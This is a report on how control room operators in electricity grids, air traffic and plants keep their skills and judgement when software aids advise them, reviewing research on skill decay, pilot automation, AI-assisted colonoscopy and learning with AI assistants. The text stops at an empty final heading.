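# How control room operators keep their skills and their own judgement when machines advise them

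## What do control room operators do, and what kinds of advice do machines give them?

In a control room, a few people monitor and control a system that is too large, too fast or too dangerous to run from beside the machinery. Electricity grids, air traffic services, nuclear and chemical plants, and ambulance and fire services all have control rooms. Job titles vary, such as "controller" in air traffic and "dispatcher" in the emergency services, but this report uses "operator" for all of them.

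Software has helped operators for decades, at first mostly by sounding alarms. Increasingly, it also forecasts what will happen and recommends what to do. In this report, an aid is software that gives an operator an alarm, a diagnosis, a forecast or a recommended action, and leaves the action to the operator. Because a trained person still decides, safety depends on that person remaining able to do the work without the aid and to notice when the aid is wrong.

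### Two hours of work

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system of eastern and southern Australia from two control rooms, which are connected by a permanent video link and have two operators each on shift. In *Control Room of the Future*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) put eye-tracking glasses on two AEMO staff, one with about two years' experience and one with five, and recorded them through simulated hours at the training desks. One simulated hour imitated an ordinary day, with minor outages and occasional generator trips. Each desk has seven screens, and the training scenarios use 28 applications, ten or twelve of them heavily.

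The operator spends much of such an hour monitoring, looking between the alarm list, the market summary and the single-line diagram, a schematic of the whole network that trainees have to memorise. The more experienced participant spent about six minutes of the hour on the diagram, in short spells. When an alarm shows that a line has tripped, meaning that protective equipment has disconnected it, the operator has to diagnose which line has gone, where its power is flowing instead, and what else is close to its limit. In the recording, this check took two and a half minutes and fourteen switches between ten windows.

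The operator then plans a response. In a longer episode, the same participant moved from an alarm to the constraints, the limits that stop the electricity market from dispatching generators in a pattern the network cannot carry, and needed five more windows to do so. Operators also searched by hand for the procedure that fitted the event, and AEMO staff told the researchers that one such procedure is about 170 pages long. The operator may then act by changing a constraint or, at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, by telephoning directions for a particular switch, as Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) describe in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. Afterwards the operator checks whether the flow has come down and whether the action has overloaded another line, then goes back to monitoring. The two Australian participants arranged their screens quite differently,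 and their timings should not be read as averages.

An en route air traffic controller handles aircraft that are climbing, cruising or starting to descend through a block of airspace called a sector. Two people usually share a sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots, while the planner works out solutions and telephones the neighbouring sectors. Most events that require action happen in the airspace, and the controller learns of them from new information on a display or a voice in the headset (National Academies, *Flight to the Future*, 1997).

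*The Area Controller*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the job as a loop of scanning, planning and executing that runs for an hour or two until the next break. The controller looks at each aircraft for a second or two and tries to check every one at least once a minute. Suppose one aircraft must soon descend through the level of another, 2,000 feet below it. The controller estimates how close the two will come and compares that with the legal minimum plus a small buffer. If the gap is too small, the plan might be to turn the upper aircraft 15 degrees to the right, wait for the gap to open, clear it to descend, turn it back onto a parallel heading, and let it resume its own navigation once it is safely below. The controller has to give each radio instruction at the right moment, then check that the aircraft has complied.

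Little of this work is visible from outside. For *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce*, Hall, Grigg and colleagues (2025) spent about 60 hours observing operations at the Seattle, Oakland and Miami centres and divided the work of the radar controller and the radar associate into 368 tasks. They found that controllers maintain a running mental model, which they call "the picture", and support it with simple techniques, such as drawing a ring around an aircraft to remind themselves that another may come too close.

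### Skill and situation awareness

Manual skill is the ability to carry out control actions by hand with the right timing and size, as when a plant operator eases a valve open so that the level in a tank settles instead of swinging. Cognitive skill is the ability to diagnose, predict, plan and choose among actions. The grid operator's hour is almost entirely cognitive work, and so is most of the air traffic controller's, though timing the second turn takes some of both skills. The distinction matters when applying evidence from aviation to control rooms, because an autopilot takes over manual work, whereas the newer control room aids mostly take over diagnosis, prediction and choice.

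Both hours also depend on situation awareness. The usual account, from the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting where the system is heading. Hall and colleagues watched a supervisor use all three. The supervisor read the traffic and staffing displays (perceiving), saw that one sector would become too busy to leave whole (understanding), and worked out that the surge would arrive soon after a controller was due back from a break (projecting). The supervisor still called that controller over the intercom to make sure. A person can manage the first level and fail at the third, for example by reading every figure on the screens correctly but not foreseeing that a line will overload in twenty minutes.

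### Where a machine can help

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give the standard classification of ways to automate a task in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide a task into four stages, each of which designers can automate a little or a lot, independently of the others.

The first stage is gathering information. In air traffic control, a data link called Mode S puts flight parameters on the controller's screen that the pilot would otherwise have to read out. The second stage is analysing that information. Conflict detection software projects flight paths and flags pairs of aircraft that will come too close. At the third stage, the machine helps to choose an action. TenneT's GridOptions tool checks for congestion (lines loaded beyond their limits) up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways of reconfiguring substations to relieve it. It shows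 several plans with the evidence for and against each, whereas a simpler tool would offer one plan to accept or reject. The fourth stage is carrying out the action. The Optimizer used by Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, automatically buys and activates control energy, the reserve power that keeps generation and consumption in balance (Swissgrid, 2026).

With parallel advice, the operator sees an aid's advice while also working on the situation and keeping control of it. The machine may contribute at any of the first three stages, but the operator keeps the fourth. Viebahn and colleagues recorded how operators use such advice at TenneT. The operator opens the forecast for the default configuration, finds the congested hours and looks up which lines are overloaded and by how much. The operator calls up the alternative plans only after that, then compares them and reads off the switching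 actions. Some operators skipped the last step because they already knew which switches a plan involved.

Under automatic control, the machine acts and the person watches. Swissgrid's Optimizer began as an advisory tool, but operators hardly used it, partly because it took too long, so the company brought interns into the control room to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it into an autopilot. Operators now review its results regularly, so they use their judgement after it acts instead of before. The company calls the change a success but publishes no figures with its account.

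A system that needs a human's approval before it can act is easy to confuse with parallel advice. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish such systems from those that run under supervision, where a human can interrupt. They would keep the approval rule for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service after a failure. But a person whose only task is to approve may have only the machine's proposal to go on, whereas someone receiving parallel advice has been reading the alarms and the diagram all along and could have acted without the aid.

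In a shadow mode trial, the machine receives live data and researchers record its decisions without showing them to the operators or carrying them out. Researchers can compare the machine's decisions with the operators', but they cannot learn how its advice affects the operators, because the operators never see it.

### Aids in use and aids on trial

Grid control rooms commonly use tools for monitoring and situation awareness, but tools that recommend plans are new. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe AI decision support there as still at an early stage, with GridOptions among the first such tools deployed in a control room. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) surveyed the field for its *Network Topology Optimisation* and found software for choosing network configurations partly developed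 and operational at 13 grid operators. None of the software yet handled heat limits, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. Operators usually receive its recommendations from a support team that runs the simulations. Speed is another obstacle. LF Energy (2026), an open-source energy software organisation, reports in a case study of TenneT that one European security calculation took longer to run than the interval it was meant to serve. Generative models were at an even earlier stage. NREL's *Co-Simulation Meets AI* (2025) was a conference demonstration of a language model meant for grid control rooms.

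Air traffic controllers have used aids for longer. SKYbrary lists conflict detection, "what-if" probes that test an instruction before the controller gives it, and monitors that flag an aircraft straying from its clearance. Controllers have some choice about using them. Hall and colleagues treat the conflict probe as an optional step in resolving a conflict, and saw oceanic controllers at Oakland search for other altitudes when they did not like the ones the system suggested. SESAR JU, the European air traffic research partnership, plans in its *Automation roadmap* for machines to exchange routine messages with each other while people concentrate on what is too complex to automate.

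The established aids in nuclear and process plants are alarm systems and, in newer plants, computerised procedures that guide the crew through a response. Researchers have studied using machine learning to diagnose problems in such plants, mostly in simulators. Dispatch rooms have long used software that turns a caller's answers into a priority code and recommends which vehicle to send.

### What operators say they want

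In August 2025, Goodwin and colleagues held a workshop with ten people from AEMO's control rooms, including operators, trainers and managers, and collected 62 notes on what a future control room should do. Participants mostly wanted machines to help with chores such as filtering alarms, preparing shift handovers and finding the right page of the right procedure, with the operator still reviewing and confirming each action. They were also interested in recommended actions, provided that decisions still rested on human judgement. That October, about 60 people from electricity, gas, water and fire services at an Australian control room conference raised similar wishes about routine tasks and recommendations.

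Attitudes towards a particular tool are often less favourable. When Swissgrid introduced the first Optimizer, its operators asked "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" At TenneT, all eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in its evaluation. They had little familiarity with AI, and their trust was 69 out of 100, which Viebahn and colleagues call moderate. The test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice, so it cannot show whether that level of trust is appropriate. The international federation of air traffic controllers, IFATCA, complains in *The future of Air Traffic Management* that new working tools have regularly disappointed over the last decades and that the industry has never settled what the controller's role should be.

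The largest and least specific survey, *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025), put eight imagined uses of AI to aviation professionals of all kinds on behalf of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Two thirds of them rejected at least one use, but that figure includes anyone who accepted the other seven. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, according to Aerospace Testing International, which also reports a worry among respondents that human knowledge and abilities would degrade if AI took over tasks, even partially.

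### Why the person still has to be good at the job

An aid may fail, or its owner may withdraw it. Data feeds drop out, software crashes, and a model trained on last year's network may no longer fit this year's. NESO lists fragility to network changes among the general weaknesses of machine-learned methods. The operator must still deal with the tripped line, so unaided performance matters, meaning how well the operator does the task with the aid switched off. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need to perform well unaided.

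An aid may also be wrong while it is still running. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically in conditions its rules don't adequately cover. More ordinary gaps can also mislead operators. At the American centres, supervisors use a monitor that predicts how full each sector will be, but it leaves out aircraft flying under visual flight rules. Supervisors know this, so they also walk over and look at the radar scopes. This works only if they know what the monitor omits and can still read a scope.

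## Which skills fade when they are not used, and how fast?

Most writing on this question goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants. Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can add to the operator's difficulties, because the machine takes over the routine work and leaves the emergencies to the operator. Her main concern was automatic control, and machines that only give advice may do less harm to skill because the operator still takes every action.

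### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge held that when operators only monitor a plant instead of controlling it, their physical skills deteriorate, "particularly the refinements of gain and timing", meaning how far to move a control and when. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing around the target. From this she inferred that an experienced operator who has long been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". That is plausible, but the studies, as she describes them, compared different people and did not follow anyone through years of monitoring.

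She made a similar case for cognitive skill. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Her example was a subject that readers had once passed an exam in and then forgotten. Knowledge of how a plant behaves also develops only when operators use it and see the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. These are general claims about memory, which she applied to operators without taking measurements.

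An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge wrote that "one can argue" that the operator then needs more skill than average. She inferred this rather than observing it, and some takeovers will be easy. She also pointed out that a rusty operator may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a misjudged action a minute earlier.

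In 1983, Bainbridge reported "some concern" that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had learned to run them by hand, skills that later operators would not have. This was a prediction at the time. If it is right, a plant's safety record will be better in the first years after automation than in later years.

Her last irony, which she qualifies with "perhaps", follows from the others. The most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training" because people rarely need to intervene in them.

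Four decades later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) returned to Bainbridge's paper in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. They agree with her that someone who monitors a machine needs skill too, since an unskilled person would not know what to look for. They add that she "did not address explicitly" the common assumption that a machine can replace one part of a job and leave the other parts as they were. In a control room, routine work is also practice for emergencies, so automating it also affects how operators handle emergencies.

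Hollnagel and Dekker are also wary of training as a remedy. Training that drills people only in the required actions discourages them from varying what they do, which an unforeseen event may require. Bainbridge had earlier called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The 2024 paper is an essay without new measurements, so it clarifies the argument but does not test it.

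### How quickly practice disappears

Automation can greatly reduce how often crews practise manual control. In an imaginary plant with 20 faults a year that need control by hand, shared equally among five crews, each crew handles one every three months on average. If automation takes over 90 per cent of these faults, two a year remain for the whole plant, and each crew handles one every two and a half years.

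The average time between faults that a crew handles, in years, equals the number of crews divided by the number of faults a year still left to people. If the automation improves from handling 90 per cent of faults to 99 per cent, that gap grows from two and a half years to 25, which is most of a career. If faults arrive at random, some crews will wait much longer than the average. A crew's chance of going a whole year without a fault rises from about 2 per cent with no automation to 67 per cent when the automation handles 90 per cent of faults. And if one member of the crew works the controls while the others read out values, each person gets less practice than the crew does.

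The remaining faults are also unlikely to be typical of the original 20. Designers automate what they can specify, so operators will tend to be left with the unusual faults.

Training could replace the lost practice, but a plant's owner may have little reason to pay for it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an organisation whose staff and software both check work for errors. The better the software, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it is running, so the organisation spends less on keeping people skilled. In one worked example, better software raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent. But when that software first fails, the staff catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent in the organisation with the weaker software.

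The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money. Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that no existing evidence isolates the mechanism. Still, the model adds to Bainbridge's last irony, because the plants that most need to train their operators may also have the weakest incentive to do so.

### The forgetting curve

A forgetting curve plots how well people perform against the time since they last practised. It usually drops steeply at first and then levels off. In one common formula, the loss after time *t* is *A*(1 − e^(−*mt*)), where *A* is the most a person will lose and *m* sets how fast they lose it. The half-life is the time it takes to lose half of *A*.

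The best-known attempt to measure skill loss is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) collected 189 results from 53 articles and dropped 11 outliers. In each study, people learned a task, took a test, and took it again after a period without practice. Loss is the fall in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary. A loss of 1.0 would take someone from the middle of the newly trained group to about its 16th percentile.

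Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only tasks with a physical component. The table gives both sets of results, but Tatel's only for tasks scored on accuracy. The number of results behind each figure is in brackets.

| Time without practice | Loss, all tasks (Arthur and colleagues) | Loss, physical component only (Tatel) |
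|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | none (3) | in the row below |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Neither column makes a smooth curve. Different people learned different tasks in each row, so a row with many easily forgotten tasks shows a large loss whatever the interval. Half of the results in the 1998 analysis come from gaps of one to seven days, and only three from gaps of more than a year. (Its abstract gives the loss after a year as 1.4, a figure that later papers repeat, but its table gives 1.27.) The two analyses' results differ sharply for the first week, although each has about 90 results for it. This may be because Tatel left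 out tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which earlier meta-analyses had included.

Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only work-related training. It found an average loss of just 0.38 across 111 results, and no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of the gap.

Arthur and colleagues wanted to fit a forgetting curve but judged their data too unevenly distributed. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fits the levelling-off formula to their trend anyway and gets half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. At those rates, people lose three quarters of what they will ever lose in about three months for cognitive skills and seven months for physical ones. The half-lives are rough estimates, because the 1998 paper does not break down cognitive and physical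 tasks by length of gap.

A straight line fits the largest body of data about as well. Tatel later analysed studies published up to 2022 and found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and speed by 0.06, for each month of little or no use. The line for accuracy starts at a loss of 0.25, which could reflect a quick early drop followed by slower decline, and the predicted loss reaches 1.18 by twelve months. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article with the same number of source reports and the same monthly rates, estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

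Before automation, the line for accuracy predicts a loss of about 0.5 between faults for the crews in the imaginary plant. After automation, the average gap between faults is longer than the two years the line covers, and the predicted loss at two years is already 2.1. Real operators would probably lose less accuracy, because they spend their shifts around the plant and handle other events. But both of these newer analyses leave out purely mental tasks, which make up most of the work in many control rooms.

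### What slows forgetting

Earlier reviewers considered the most important protection against forgetting to be overlearning, which means continuing to practise after first getting the task right. If a trainee needs ten attempts to reach the standard, five more amount to 50 per cent overlearning. Arthur and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less of it. The effect was small in their own pooled data, but only 30 of the 178 results came with any information about overlearning, and the amounts varied little.

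In the 1998 analysis, skill loss depended most on how closely the later test resembled the original training. The loss averaged 0.94 when the two matched in place and procedure, and 2.07 when they did not. Only four results fall in the second group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction makes sense, though, and is a reason for plants to practise on simulators that respond as the real plant does.

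In Tatel's analysis, accuracy also declined more slowly when people had some chance to perform the task during the gap. The decline was slower for real-world tasks than for laboratory ones, which is encouraging because 88 per cent of the 1998 results came from laboratories.

The type of task matters most for control rooms. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. By a rough calculation, a quarter of that difference comes from how researchers scored the tasks. Accuracy scores fell about three times as far as speed scores, and researchers used accuracy for 87 per cent of the cognitive results but 72 per cent of the physical ones.

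The analysis also excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, and such rehearsal helps cognitive tasks more than physical ones. The figure of 1.15 therefore applies to people who did not rehearse, whereas an operator watching a plant can keep thinking about the task. A study of airline pilots looked at whether people do this.

### Pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works through the planned route. They flew into an airport most of them did not know. A second pilot did routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

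The researchers tested hand-flying by taking away the autopilot and then also the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. They counted a miss when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude. Most pilots flew well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all these aids off. On the approach to the runway, nobody flying without the aids missed an assigned speed or altitude. Pilots did worst in the climb after an abandoned landing, when they steered by hand with some of the automation still on. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments that way, compared with two when the automation was off.

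The pilots did less well when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer, something none of them still practised. Nearly all of them could tune the beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten the procedure. But four failed to set the course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. The serious mistakes happened when pilots did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

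The researchers also secretly disabled the failure warnings and then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong. When the altimeter lagged, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one off their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times. Those who said they practised puzzling failures in training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

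About every two minutes during normal flight, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences between them. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their cognitive skills unless they follow along while the computer works. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if less attentive pilots had always been worse navigators, and the study has no earlier scores to compare.

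Casner and colleagues summarise a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had declined significantly.

Hand-flying skills can still fade, however. Gan and Gan cite a test of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues found no such link, but they tested 16 pilots and counted only large deviations, so they could easily have missed a loss of finesse. They also warn that their result holds only for pilots who first mastered flying by hand. All of their pilots had, so the study could not test Bainbridge's worry about the first generation.

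### What this means for control rooms

Most control room aids resemble the flight management computer more than the autopilot. The computer keeps track of the situation and works out the next step, much as a grid tool checks for overloaded lines and proposes a remedy. Operators might also make mistakes much like the pilots', such as noticing an alarm but not checking it against the network diagram, or knowing every step of a procedure but losing track of which one comes next.

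If operators are like pilots, they would be most at risk of losing their skill at diagnosis and planning, and they could lose it without noticing because they would still know how to work the equipment. The problem may be milder in control rooms, though. The AEMO operator who switched between windows fourteen times to diagnose one tripped line was still getting the kind of practice that the pilots had lost in navigation. Operators also have colleagues who can point out a mistake, which the second pilot in the simulator was not allowed to do. Manual skill is also a concern in plants where people still start up equipment or steady a process by hand. The finesse that pilots seem to lose is what Bainbridge meant by gain and timing.

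Few studies have directly measured skill decay in operators. Kluge and Frank, in *Counteracting skill decay*, write that in process automation it "has not been investigated systematically". Their two experiments, with 68 participants each, used the start-up of a simulated plant and mainly compared kinds of refresher training.

*Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) describes a Dutch study of five military air traffic controllers, one of them still a student. They worked through a busy simulated session that ended with a failure of the landing system, so they had to talk an aircraft down by radar, which they rarely do in real life. They did it again after optional or compulsory extra training and two to four months without simulator practice. The researchers report no significant differences between the sessions, but they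 ran no statistical tests because there were so few participants, and two of the five were still controlling real traffic in between.

Two of the five were instructors who had not handled busy traffic for 18 months. In the first session, the one the researchers rated an expert fell below the required standard and needed the full retraining, while the one they rated a novice passed. But the researchers' model predicts that experts keep their skills longer. The two instructors also differed in age by about thirty years, and one pair is too few to confirm or refute the model.

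## Does advice weaken skill when the operator still makes every decision?

Parallel advice may weaken operators' skill at thinking of plans, even though they still carry out every action. TenneT's operators give the switching directions themselves, so they keep practising that skill. But GridOptions has already searched for plans, and the operators only have to compare the ones it found, so they may get almost no practice at thinking of plans themselves.

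### Producing an answer and recognising one

A person producing an answer has to search memory, reject whatever does not fit, and sometimes discover that the first attempt was wrong. A successful search makes the next one easier. Recognising a good answer takes less effort because the person only has to judge whether it looks right. People learning a foreign language, for example, can usually understand many more words when reading than they can recall in conversation. Psychologists call the advantage of producing an answer the generation effect. Similarly, students remember more after testing themselves than after rereading their notes.

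This suggests that an aid's effect on skill might depend on which stages of an operator's work it covers. If software flags conflicts or overloads, the operator gets less practice at scanning the displays for trouble. If it identifies the fault behind a burst of alarms, the operator checks that diagnosis against the evidence instead of working out the cause from the alarms. If it proposes actions, the operator still practises comparing them but no longer practises devising them. The operator gets as much practice as before at carrying out actions, so manual skill should survive parallel advice, but cognitive skill should weaken at the stages the aid covers.

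The size of the effect should also depend on how operators use the aid. Those who form a plan before opening the aid's list get practice that those who open the list first miss.

### The Polish endoscopists

No study of control room operators appears to have tested this prediction. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some equipment now marks suspected growths on the live video. The doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove, so the marks are a form of parallel advice.

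Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such an aid in late 2021. The aid was then on or off depending on the date, so the doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without the aid in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the aid. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

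Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

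The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the aid, so other changes that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they did not know the reason for the examination in 37 per cent of cases.

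Doctors using the aid in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own detection had got worse and the aid made up part of the loss. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such aids by comparing them with doctors whose unaided detection the aids had already weakened. But the figures could also be explained by later patients having fewer adenomas, or by everyone being more rushed.

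Doctors with decades of practice are also unlikely to have lost their skill within three months, while still doing almost half of their examinations without the aid. Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors came to rely on the aid and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an aid was on. Such a change in attention could happen quickly and might also reverse quickly.

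In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. They suggest that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails. The study did not measure where the doctors' attention went, so this too is conjecture. The Polish team, replying to these and other critics, described its work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

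### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without an aid, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a rougher measure than counting those with confirmed adenomas. The table compares their results with the Polish ones.

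| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | Without the aid, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the aid. Neither group's detection rate after the aid was removed differed significantly from its rate before the aid was introduced. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the two years or so of the study, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. A few of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

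Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the aid away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors no longer have the aid.

Another study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, observed one centre for three years after it installed an aid in half of its examination rooms. Doctors there alternated between working with and without the aid, as in Poland, but their detection without it did not decline. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), praises the study but notes that it covered a single centre and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the aid. In *Reply to Henry and East*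 (2026), Okumura's group suggests that doctors may have carried over skill they gained from the aid, but also warns against firm conclusions.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. All three colonoscopy studies concern visual search, which is more like scanning a radar display than planning how to reroute power. None of them tested whether people become worse at thinking of options.

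### Learning with help and then working alone

Experiments on learning come closer to that question, and have the advantage of assigning people to the aid at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took an exam on similar ones without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some also had a chat program based on the language model GPT-4, and some had a version instructed to give hints but withhold the answer. Teachers had supplied the hint version with correct solutions and common mistakes.

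Pupils with the ordinary chat program did 48 per cent better than the books-only group in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, and they did not realise they had learned less. Those with the hint version did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same as the books-only group in the exam.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, concluded that the main cause of the poor exam results was not the program's wrong answers but pupils using it as a "crutch", asking for solutions instead of working them out. The ordinary version was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answer to each practice problem. But if the paper is right about the main cause, a more accurate aid would not solve the problem, and might make it worse by giving people less reason to check.

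Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 people who already programmed regularly, most with at least four years' experience. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. The group that had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and was not significantly faster at the tasks on average.

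The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. The comparison between kinds of question was exploratory, but it fits the idea that people learn to diagnose problems by practising it themselves.

Screen recordings showed large differences in how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the better scorers may already have been more capable or more curious.

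### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The endoscopists already had the skill, but the pupils and programmers were still learning one, so a poor score at the end means they had learned less, not that they had lost a skill. Researchers can detect a loss by testing the same operator before the aid arrives and again later. A trainee who has used the aid since the first day has no earlier score, so researchers need a comparison group of trainees who learned without it.

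Trainees are probably at greater risk. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who use AI for a task may never develop the basic expert skills they would need to take over when it fails. Their position paper is about software agents, but the argument also applies to trainee grid operators. If an aid always identifies the tripped line and lists three remedies, a trainee could work competently for years without ever tracing a fault through the network diagram unprompted. A veteran who starts using the same aid can at least draw on years of practice at tracing faults.

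An organisation could also lose skill without any individual losing it. Imagine a control room with 20 operators who all score 80 out of 100 without the aid. Each year one retires and is replaced by a newcomer who trained with the aid and scores 60 without it. The average falls by one point a year, reaching 70 after ten years. Tests that follow individual operators would not show this decline, because nobody has got worse. This is Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators, applied to cognitive skill.

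The Norwegian results are mildly reassuring about people early in their careers, since the less experienced doctors did no worse after using the aid. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had learned the basics without the aid.

### How an aid can teach

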